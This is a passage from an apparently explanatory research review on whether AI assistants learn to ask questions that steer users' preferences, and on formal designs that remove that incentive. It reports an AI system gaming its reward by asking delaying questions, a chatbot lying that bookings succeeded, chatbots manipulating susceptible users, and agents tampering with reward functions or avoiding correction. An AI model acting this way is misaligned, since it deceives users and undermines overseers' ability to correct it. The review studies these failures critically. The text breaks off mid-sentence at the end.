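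The argument is a serious objection to the idea that a question should only reveal what someone already wants. An assistant that refused to change any preference could not teach the boot buyer about tread. Judging the assistant by the buyer's original preference would not help either, because the buyer had none about lug depth.

But the sweater study shows only that people, after getting help, stated preferences they had been unable to state a moment earlier. This could be a change in their preferences or only in what they reported. The researchers didn't ask anyone the same question twice without giving examples or an explanation in between, so some people might have come up with an answer without help. They also didn't check whether different examples would have produced different preferences, or whether people still held those preferences the next day.

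The formal model also leaves out the hardest case, in which an assistant leads users to want the wrong thing. It assumes that each user has a target item, and that the right preference for every feature is whatever that item has. If the target in the benchmark has a V-neck, an example may fail to make users aware that they want one, but it can't lead them to want a round neckline. Once users form a preference, it never changes. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are less stable. With real shoppers, the examples that help someone form a preference also give the assistant a chance to choose it for them.

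### Does asking about an action make people do it?

Researchers call the effect of questions on later actions the question-behaviour effect. They have studied it since at least 1980, mostly by asking people whether they intend or expect to do something. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%.

Most of the effects are smaller than that. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests with 54,985 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.24. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and after a standard correction for this, the estimate fell to 0.15. *Asking attitude, intention and prediction questions as a social influence technique* (Van Steen, Joinson and Carruthers)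 found a similar uncorrected estimate of 0.26 from 55 comparisons.

Randomised trials of health behaviour give a lower figure. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 of them, covering about 104,000 people and behaviour such as attending screening, getting vaccinated and drinking alcohol. The average effect was 0.06. The six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance showed no sign of an effect.

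The last column of the table converts each estimate into a percentage, assuming that half of people would do something if nobody asked them about it.

| Evidence | Average effect (d) | Share who would do it after being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 0.24 | 61% |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.15 | 57% |
| Miles and colleagues, all health trials | 0.06 | 53% |
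| Miles and colleagues, six preregistered trials | −0.02 | 49% |

The two reviews cover different studies, and differences in study quality don't fully explain the gap between their results. In the health trials with the lowest risk of bias, Miles and colleagues still found an effect of 0.07. Wood and colleagues included many laboratory experiments, where the average effect was 0.38, compared with 0.17 in the field. In a commentary on the 2015 review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared it with their own earlier review and judged the case for using such questions in public health to be limited.

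The effect on consumer behaviour was 0.34, the largest of any category, although this figure is not corrected for publication bias. Questions that asked people to predict what they would do had an effect of 0.29. Questions about what they intended to do, which are closer to what a travel assistant would normally ask, had an effect of 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Effects shrank as more time passed between the question and the behaviour.

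These studies show that people's actions changed, or in some cases their reports of their actions. They don't show that people's preferences changed. One explanation is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, which makes people more likely to act on it. People who like the sea would then become more likely to go, and people who dislike it would become less likely to go, without any change in their preferences. Some experiments have found that questions reduce a behaviour among people who dislike it. But when Wood and colleagues tested this explanation and several others across all the studies, they found little support for any of them.

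In the holiday example, suppose the assistant serves people's later preferences, and asking about the sea moves those preferences as much as questions moved actions in the health trials. Then 53% of people would want the sea afterwards, instead of 50%. If answers were still 80% truthful, the assistant's expected payoff would rise from 6.4 to about 6.5, the same as with a neutral question that people answered truthfully 81% of the time. If the shift were as large as the one for consumer behaviour, 65% of people would want the sea and the payoff would be about 6.9, the same as with a neutral question answered truthfully 86% of the time. Either shift would give the assistant a reason to prefer asking about the sea, but a slightly more informative neutral question would outweigh the smaller shift.

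### Less checking after a question

The question-behaviour effect concerns the action that the question mentions. Answering questions can also affect how people treat the assistant's reply. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues studied this in *Is That Clear?* (2026) with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or choosing an apartment. Half first answered two clarifying questions in each task, and the other half got a reply straight away.

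Each task had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a free choice. In one task, people had to get a smart lock fitted within a week, but they could install it themselves or have someone else do it. Two of the three replies that each person saw broke one requirement. An assistant might ask who should install the lock, then recommend one that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. People could spot the mistake by comparing the reply with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

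| Measure | No questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies where the person named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

All these differences except the last are statistically significant. The effect size was −0.54 for review time and 0.38 for the share of replies accepted, both larger than the average effects in the reviews of questions and later behaviour. People who had answered questions felt the assistant understood them better and felt less need to double-check its replies, but they did not report significantly more trust in it.

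Some of the extra acceptance was justified. When the assistant asked no questions, it made the free choices at random, so its replies were less likely to suit the person. People who were asked no questions requested changes based on personal preference more often, at 19% compared with 11%. But acceptance rose by about as much for faulty replies as for correct ones, so people had not become better at telling them apart.

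Zheng and colleagues also compared mistakes in different parts of the reply. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted the reply when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about. They named the mistake in 23% of cases when it was in a part they had discussed, compared with 37% when it wasn't. Answering a question about who would install the lock may have made people feel that the whole installation was settled, including the delivery date, which nobody had discussed.

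The researchers measured this change in behaviour within minutes and did not test whether people remained less careful afterwards. The experiment provides no evidence that preferences changed. Nobody had to live in the apartment or use the lock they chose, and everyone who finished the tasks and passed the attention checks got the same bonus, so people might check more carefully when the decision is real.

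Even a well-intentioned assistant should subtract this effect from the value of asking. In the holiday example, suppose people check the booking and get a wrong one corrected 61% of the time if they haven't answered a question, and 48% of the time if they have. These are the shares of faulty replies that people in the experiment did not accept unchanged. Without a question, their expected value is 5 + 0.5 × 6 × 0.61 = 6.83. After the neutral question, it is 6.4 + (0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 10) × 0.48 = 7.17, so the question is worth 0.34. It would have been worth 0.55 if asking had not made people less careful. An assistant that ignores people's checking would value it at 1.4.

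An assistant scored on how often people accept its bookings would have a worse problem. Suppose it asks a question, ignores the answer and books the sea for everyone, so half the bookings are wrong. If the acceptance rates from the experiment applied, asking would raise the share of bookings accepted unchanged from 50% to 64%. It would also lower people's payoff from 6.83 to 6.44, because they would correct fewer mistakes. This calculation assumes people become less careful just because they have answered a question. In the experiment, the assistant always used the answers to tailor its reply, so Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the tailoring.

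## Have trained assistants learned to ask steering questions?

In the experiments on people, researchers wrote the questions. A program could learn to ask steering questions by itself, but only if its training includes someone its questions can influence and a score that rises when they influence that person. Most systems trained to find out what people want have had neither. Training on users' approval can provide both, and it has produced manipulative replies. However, none of the studies cited here tests whether a model chooses questions for their effect on the person.

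### An assistant that learns by watching

The assistant in *AssistanceZero* plays Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only its partner can see the plan of the house they are building. Both can move around, place blocks and break them, and both gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

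The assistant cannot send messages, so it never asks questions in the ordinary sense. It learns from what its partner does. When the partner outlines a foundation, the assistant digs it out. When the assistant has built the walls too high and the partner breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant breaks the others. Placing a block to see whether the partner removes it would count as a query, but the researchers do not report testing whether the assistant does this.

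The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by planning ahead. A neural network predicts the hidden plan and the partner's next action, and the assistant uses those predictions to search through possible moves. An assistant using this method built 27% of the house, compared with at most 7% in the same tests for one using a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together from one noisy reward.

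The researchers made a simulated partner by recording five people over 18 building sessions, training a network to imitate them, and adding some planning so that it built about as fast as a real person. With this partner, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3%. In a study, 16 people rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human.

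The simulated partner reacts to what the assistant builds, so the assistant can influence the partner's next actions. But the house plan stays fixed throughout a game, and the reward depends on that plan. If the assistant got its partner to build a different house, both would lose points.

A small change to the reward can weaken this protection. While trying to improve the standard method, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping its partner from acting, then placing the blocks itself. The assistant would have a reason to influence its partner's behaviour even though the partner's goal would still be fixed.

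The researchers also sketch a version for chatbots, in which one language model plays a person with a written task and another judges whether the conversation completed it. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions. Talking the simulated person into a different task wouldn't help the chatbot, because the judge would still check the conversation against the original description.

### Language models that ask questions

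M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask people about images they want. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. Another language model played the user. It was given the full description and told to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of missing details it had recovered.

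When allowed one question per missing detail, the model recovered 27.7% of the missing details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it couldn't ask anything, training made almost no difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

In a follow-up study, 76 people tried to get the assistant to reproduce a photograph. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per image with the trained version and 4.9 with the untrained one, and the trained version's images matched the photographs better. The trained version's questions were about 21 words longer, and fewer seemed to be yes-or-no questions.

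This training could not reward steering, because the reward counted only details in the original description, even if a leading question might have got the simulated user to agree to something false. The human study wasn't suited to finding side effects either, since someone looking at a photograph of a red car is unlikely to decide they want a blue one. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences are often uncertain or still developing when they delegate a task.

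Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a value-of-information assistant that doesn't need training. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. The simulated user also answers from a fixed list of preferences.

The way this assistant evaluates questions could still allow steering. In the version that handles ambiguous questions, the assistant uses one prompt to predict how a user with each possible intention would answer, then another to score how well each intention fits the conversation. Nothing forces the predictions and scores to be consistent, so the assistant could overrate a leading question, as the holiday assistant with two conflicting models did. The experiments don't test for this.

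### Models disagree about what is worth asking

Developers often leave the choice of questions to an off-the-shelf language model, and these models differ considerably in what information they rate as worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, compared 11 of them. They gave each model a topic and a short argument, asked whether the argument provided information worth pursuing, and recorded the probability of the answer "Yes". Each model judged 142 arguments against 71 topics. The correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

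One argument was that a multi-party system could make it harder to pass policies. Every model gave it a high score when the topic was multi-party systems. When the topic was opposing collectivism, the smallest Llama model gave it 0.97, while all three Qwen models gave it roughly zero.

These differences added up over a simulated interview in which the model chose one of seven possible views to ask about at each of 100 steps. One Qwen model covered about 45 topics on average, while Phi-4-mini covered about 23 and stayed on each for longer. When the prompt said that repeated information was less valuable, the same Qwen model's average score for views similar to ones the person had already confirmed fell from 0.82 to 0.26. With a neutral prompt, it barely fell.

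Two assistants with the same instructions could therefore raise very different subjects with the same person. Asking people about an action can make them slightly more likely to do it, so the choice of model might inadvertently affect what they do. But the study gives no evidence of an incentive to influence anyone. The models received no reward, and the simulated person confirmed each view with 50% probability, whatever the model had asked before. De Lima and Yang chose this rule so that their results wouldn't depend on a particular theory of how people respond.

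Other simulated users might be easier to influence, depending on how developers train them. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator that is trained to predict what the person says next in real conversations and is then used to train agents. If questions changed people's minds in those conversations, the simulator could learn to imitate those changes. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes training that discourages such changes by checking the simulated user's messages against a full statement of its assigned goals. A simulated user that never departs from this statement makes training more reliable, but an assistant can't learn to steer it, and developers can't use it to test whether the assistant would steer a real person.

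### Training on users' approval

Real users can change their minds, and some companies train on their reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its Composer model as often as every five hours using rewards based on how users respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

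Composer is the clearest example here of a model learning to ask questions because asking improved its score. It benefited from the delay whatever the user answered, so this isn't steering.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with this kind of cheating when it works with real users, who are trying to get things done. That is plausible for a model that avoids work, but less reassuring about steering, because a user may be satisfied with the result if the model's question led them to want an easier task.

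In an older experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Much like the face-value rule, this training rewarded satisfaction however the model obtained it. They designed some of the users to be easy to influence.

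In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as though nothing had happened, or to discourage the trip with replies such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

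That is a steering question in form, and training reinforced it because of its effect on the user's rating. But the chatbot already had the information that the user wanted the trip, and had failed to book it, so it was not choosing between ways to find out what the user wanted.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They also found that when only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treat the rest normally. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a model that had learned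 to ask steering questions might also pass these tests.

### Advice that leans towards the model's opinion

More recent evidence comes from ordinary models that had not been trained to manipulate users for an experiment. In *Advising or Convincing*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose a side on each of 220 contested questions, on subjects from public policy to etiquette and software. Then, in new conversations, a user said which side they were leaning towards and asked for help thinking the question through.

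Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where positive scores favour the side the tested model had chosen. Each question produced a pair of scores, one for a user who leaned towards the model's side and one for a user who leaned against it. The average of the pair is the model's "own influence", and half the difference is the user's "ask influence". For example, Grok 4.6 argued against cancelling student debt whichever way the user leaned. Both replies in one pair scored +4, so its own influence was 4 and the ask influence was 0. A model that fully backed each user would score +4 and −4, so its own influence would be 0 and the ask influence would be 4.

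The table shows averages for the public policy questions.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies that reached no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

On these questions, most models followed the user or avoided a verdict. Models favored their own side most on moral questions and least on public policy. But all six could stop favoring it when the user asked for the best case for a particular view. In those cases, ask influence averaged 3.87 across all subjects and own influence was close to zero.

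Across all subjects, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model and 16% of the time when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had its own view.

A model might criticise positions it disagrees with only because the arguments for them are weaker. To test whether a model's own position affects its advice, Pradhan and colleagues altered the internal activity of the three models with public weights, pushing against the pattern that distinguishes agreement with the user from disagreement. This reversed the average lean of the replies in two of them, with Qwen's going from +1.29 to −1.76.

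The study concerns advice, and it doesn't measure whether users changed their minds or show that training rewarded the models for changing them. Each conversation ended after one reply, so no model could use a user's answer to a question. Some replies did contain questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 5, which opposed making pair programming a team's default, asked a user who favoured it what problem they were actually solving. The judges scored the whole reply at +2.5, towards the model's side, so the question's contribution is unknown.

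### The missing test

To test the choice of question on its own, researchers would have to offer a model two questions that reveal the same amount about θ, only one of which also pushes the person towards an outcome the model scores higher.

Suppose the holiday assistant faces such a choice and can send "Sea or mountains?" either alone or with a link to a beach video, which people watch only after answering. The video turns half of the mountain-lovers into sea-lovers. With or without the link, answers match the original preference 80% of the time, so both versions provide 0.28 bits of information about it. The expected payoff depends on how the designer scores the booking.

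| How the designer scores the booking | Question alone | Question with beach video |
|---|---|---|
| Later preference, with the sea worth 10 and the mountains 6 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Later preference, with the sea worth 6 and the mountains 10 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Original preference, with either set of payoffs | 6.4 | 6.4 |

If an assistant trained on later preferences sends the video when the sea is worth more and stops when the mountains are worth more, it has learned to steer. If it sends the video in every case, it may have a habit of adding links. Researchers could train another copy on original preferences for comparison. They would also need training users whose preferences can change, because an assistant trained only with fixed users might leave out the video because it never had a chance to learn what the video does.

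Running the test on simulated users would be cheap, but the result would apply to people only if the simulation captured how questions change them. Testing real people could require a large sample. If the video raised the share who wanted the sea from 50% to 53%, about as much as questions changed behaviour in the health trials, researchers would need roughly 4,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

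## Which formal designs remove the incentive, and what do they cost?

An assistant scored on what people want later gains by sending them a beach video, but one scored on what they originally wanted does not. Designers can therefore remove an incentive to influence people by changing the score. They can also change how the assistant learns from answers, or limit what it can say. None of these designs deals with all three kinds of influence (on the answer, on the preference behind it, and on what the person believes or does next), and most make the assistant less useful.

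### Routes from the question to the reward

A diagram of the holiday example has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The question affects the answer, the answer affects the booking, and the booking affects the reward. The person's preference affects both the answer and the reward. The beach photograph adds an arrow from the question to the preference. A question that leads the person to turn down a hiking invitation adds an arrow from the question to the person's plans, which also affect the reward.

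Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use such diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to find out what an agent has reason to influence. An agent can have a reason to change something only if the arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to its reward. If every path from that thing to the reward passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. An arrow shows only that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

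### A fixed preference that the assistant never sees

In the standard assistance game, no arrow runs into θ, the person's preference. The answer affects the reward only through the assistant's later booking, so the assistant has no reason to want "sea" more than "mountains". Everitt and colleagues call this design direct learning. They prove that the agent's only possible reason to influence the person's answers is to make them more informative, as long as three assumptions hold:

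- The answer affects nothing except what the agent learns.
- The answer reveals nothing about how the world works, only what the person wants.
- The reward doesn't depend on the answer itself.

The face-value rule breaks the last assumption. The first assumption fails if people act on what they have just said. Someone who answers "sea" may then turn down the hiking trip, so the answer affects the reward without going through the assistant's booking. Direct learning therefore removes the incentive to steer the answer. It also removes the incentive to change the preference if the designer defines θ as the original preference. It doesn't rule out an incentive to change what the person does next.

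The designer also has to supply a response model that includes the effect of each question, because the assistant never observes θ or the true reward and so can't learn the model from its own data. Designers usually assume that people are roughly rational, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe answers the agent has already distorted. A wrong model can also make the assistant ignore people. For example, if the model treats complaints after a booking as noise, the assistant will keep a beach booking even after the person says they hate the beach.

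Even with a correct model, the assistant may have too strong an incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. A perfectly reliable answer would raise the holiday assistant's expected payoff from 6.4 to 8, so it would annoy the person to get one as long as the annoyance lowered the payoff by no more than 1.6. It might also read their private messages, which would carry no penalty if the designer had left privacy out of the reward.

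### What the person would have said

Counterfactual learning scores the assistant on the answer the person would have given if the assistant had behaved in some standard way. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* illustrates this with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what was written. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself. The counterfactual version tells it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if we had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

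The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy π, such as asking the neutral question. In each environment μ, this policy would lead to certain histories h, and the original learning process ρ assigns a reward function R to each. Averaging over those histories gives

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side contains the default policy but not what the agent actually does, so the agent can't change the result.

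This works even for an assistant that takes answers at face value. If the right trip is defined as the one the person would have named in reply to the neutral question, then asking that question reveals the right trip, and the assistant expects 8. The leading question gets the same replies from everyone, so the assistant learns nothing from it, books the sea, and expects 5. The strong beach photograph is just as useless, because no answer given after it would change the booking. Under the ordinary face-value rule, the assistant preferred the leading question because it expected 9.8 from it and 8 from the neutral one.

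The person still gets only 6.4, because the assistant treats the 20% of mistaken answers to the neutral question as correct. A bad default does more damage. If the designer chose the leading question as the default, the assistant would know that 95% of people would have said "sea", and would expect 9.5 from booking the sea without asking anyone, but people would get 5.

The default policy determines which answers count as correct. In the career gridworld, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the default policy was to walk straight to her. If the default is instead to turn the assistant off, as in the envelope example, there may be no answer to predict, because nobody would have asked the question.

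Counterfactual learning has one practical advantage over direct learning. The assistant has to predict what people would say rather than what they want, and it can check its predictions by asking some people the neutral question. Everitt and colleagues note that the assistant can learn to make these predictions if the process that produces answers works the same way in the real and imagined cases. But it can never observe both cases for the same person. Counterfactual and direct learning can also both require a lot of computation.

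The assistant may also ignore a real correction that the customer would not have made under the default policy. Suppose it mentions that storms are forecast on the coast, and the customer switches from the sea to the mountains. Under the default policy, the customer would not have heard the forecast and would have said "sea", so an assistant following a strict version of the design still books a trip to the sea.

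### Judging the future by today's reward function

Many systems store a reward function that people can update, and such a system may have a reason to tamper with it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that should bring diamonds to a goal area. At first, its reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The agent can have the function corrected by meeting the user, or change it directly by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximiser makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

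One remedy is to have the agent evaluate every future it considers with its current reward function. Rewriting the function then brings no direct gain, but the new function would guide the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current function, and so avoids the user, who might correct it. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its current function has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. This holds if the stored function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and evaluates only the state of the world, not later versions of itself.

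| Agent | What it does in the gridworld |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it observes | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores future changes | Doesn't avoid the user, gets corrected and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
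| Counterfactual learning, with a default of going to the user | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

These are the best policies for each design, which they worked out by reasoning and not by training agents.

In the holiday example, the assistant currently values a sea trip at 5 and a mountain trip at 3. Suppose it will take the person's answer at face value, and it plans for the resulting change in its goal. The neutral question would lead it to book the mountains half the time, so it expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4 from asking, compared with 5 from staying silent. If it had to ask something, it would choose the leading question, which it values at 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.9. So an assistant designed not to rewrite its goal still has a reason to steer the answer, in order to keep its goal as it is.

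An assistant that ignores future changes to its goal doesn't steer, but it still needs a separate rule for when to ask.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns about θ in a way it can't influence, and it ignores the possibility that someone will replace the learning process. This gives it a reason to ask questions without giving it a reason to resist correction if its designer discovers that the response model is wrong.

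A system can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another gridworld, an agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. A booking assistant might write "prefers the sea" in a customer's profile if its reward depended on the entry. One solution is to base rewards on the full history of what the agent has done and observed. A history-based reward function that prevents this tampering exists whenever some fixed plan reliably does the task, but the simplest one rewards only that plan, and a designer who already knew the plan would have little need to train the agent. Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding the agent according to what it believes about the world. An assistant that wrote the profile entry itself would know that the entry isn't evidence of what the customer wants. This design requires a reward function that interprets the assistant's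 beliefs correctly.

### Ignoring value that comes from changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove only one route from the diagram. They divide the state of the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part, such as a person's preferences or political beliefs. It is hard to specify a reward for the delicate part, and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. The agent therefore gets credit for everything its action achieves except through changes to the delicate part.

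To calculate this, the designer picks a default action ā and works out how the delicate state Z would have developed after it. The agent then evaluates each possible action a as though Z had developed in that way:

U(a, Z_ā)

No path now runs from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control Z. But this doesn't give the agent an incentive to leave Z alone, and Farquhar and colleagues state that it may still change Z systematically as a side effect.

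The difference matters for the beach photograph. Suppose the default action is to ask the neutral question without it. The assistant then calculates as though the photograph changed nobody's preference, so it treats answers given after the photograph as still 80% truthful about what people originally wanted. Both versions of the question are therefore worth 6.4, and the assistant has no reason to show the photograph or to avoid it. If the photograph made answers even slightly clearer, the assistant would show it. It would then misread the replies, because 74% of mountain-lovers would now say "sea". By people's original preferences, the outcome would be worth about 4.8, less than if the assistant had asked nothing.

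A designer could remove only the arrow from the changed preference to the reward. The assistant would then account for the photograph's effect on the answers, value the photograph at 5, and ask the neutral question instead. But the photograph could still affect the booking by changing the preference and, through it, the answer. If people with stronger preferences answer more reliably, the assistant could gain by strengthening people's existing preferences.

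Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to fill in the delicate state. The most principled is to simulate how it would develop under a trusted default policy. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how such states usually change, or freeze the state at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues also treat several earlier designs as versions of the same idea. Counterfactual reward functions use a default policy, and an agent that judges the future by its current reward function uses a frozen value.

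Their first experiment is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent that evaluates its plans as though the person will stay on the path takes the long path. When the researchers made that agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. An assistant built like this wouldn't change a mountain-lover's preference on purpose, but if it did so by accident, it would treat the new preference as its starting point.

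They also simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. Treating users' interests as delicate slowed but didn't stop the change in those interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations shifted users' interests, and accurate ones shifted them faster because they showed the same topics repeatedly.

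The design is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that a counterexample can disprove stability but that proving it is an open problem. The near-zero average effect of questions in preregistered health trials is mildly reassuring about ordinary questions, but those trials didn't cover photographs or long conversations. Experiments also can't in general identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

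### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's evaluations should count when their preferences can change.

To apply these to the holiday example, suppose the assistant can see what a customer wants at every stage. The customer starts out wanting the mountains, and the strong photograph has a 90% chance of making them want the sea. If the assistant shows the photograph and then books whatever the customer wants, the expected value by their later preference is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Without the photograph, it is 6.

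| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Shows the photograph |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows the photograph |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Books the mountains |
| Natural shifts reward | Whoever the person would have become without the AI | Books the mountains, if they would not have changed |
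| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Books the mountains without the photograph |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Has no reason to show the photograph or ask a question |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designer chooses | Books whatever that version wants |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Depends on what would happen without the assistant |

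Final reward gives an AI system the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores everything they wanted earlier. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge a reply after reading it. Myopic reward can still favour influence that raises reward immediately, as clickbait does. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right preferences to privilege, but it provides no method for picking them.

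**Initial reward** adds up the value of every step as judged by θ₀, the person's mental state at the start:

Σ_t R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

An assistant that optimizes the person's initial reward gains nothing by making them easier to please, but it may stop them from changing. In one imagined case, a robot helps someone play a kitchen game. At first the person cares only about the score and delivering plates of soup, but the more often they do a task, the more they enjoy it. Optimizing real-time reward gives the robot a reason to block the plates until the person starts carrying onions, because each soup needs three onions and the person could enjoy three deliveries instead of one. Optimizing initial reward gives it a reason to keep the person away from the onions so that they never start to enjoy carrying them.

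An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also push people away from what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. Similarly, in the holiday example, if looking at a beach photograph is worth 0.1 to the mountain-lover, the assistant gets 6.1 by showing one and then booking the mountains. Nine times out of ten, the person will then go on a trip they no longer want.

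**Natural shifts reward** tries to avoid trapping people in their old preferences. It weights each possible mental state by how likely it would have been at that time if the AI had done nothing:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Suppose 40% of mountain-lovers would come to want the sea by summer without any help. The assistant then values a sea trip at 0.4 × 10 = 4 and a mountain trip at 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so it books the sea for all of them, including the 60% who still want the mountains. This happens because the formula uses what people like them would probably have wanted rather than what they want now. The objective also assigns no value to helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. It can still favour influence, as with the would-be poet, who would have kept his ambition without the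 AI.

**Constrained real-time reward** serves the person's current preference at each moment, but allows only policies that keep every possible preference change exactly as likely as it would be without the AI. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this allows is doing nothing. A question that raised the share of people who want the sea from 50% to 53% would break the rule.

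The constraint can also allow influence, because it compares only overall probabilities. Suppose half of all mountain-lovers would come to want the sea without any influence from the assistant, equally often in summer and winter, and a sea trip is worth 10 in summer but 2 in winter. An assistant that made every summer customer change and stopped every winter customer from changing would keep the overall share at half but raise the average payoff from 6 to 8. The gain would come from controlling which customers change, just as the slanted booking form's gain came from controlling which customers said "sea".

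A designer could relax the constraint by allowing a small amount of influence. Kanwal and Tran sketch a similar design, which limits how far an AI may go in several respects. One limit is on how much people would object to the outcome, judged by the preferences they end up with. That would still allow the beach photograph, because people who come to want the sea are happy to go there. A limit on how much preferences change would work better, but an assistant that serves later preferences would have a reason to change them as much as the limit allowed. If it were allowed to convert 3% of customers to the sea, it would do so, for a gain of about 0.1.

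**ParetoUD** doesn't choose between the person's possible selves. It requires that none of them would prefer the AI to do nothing:

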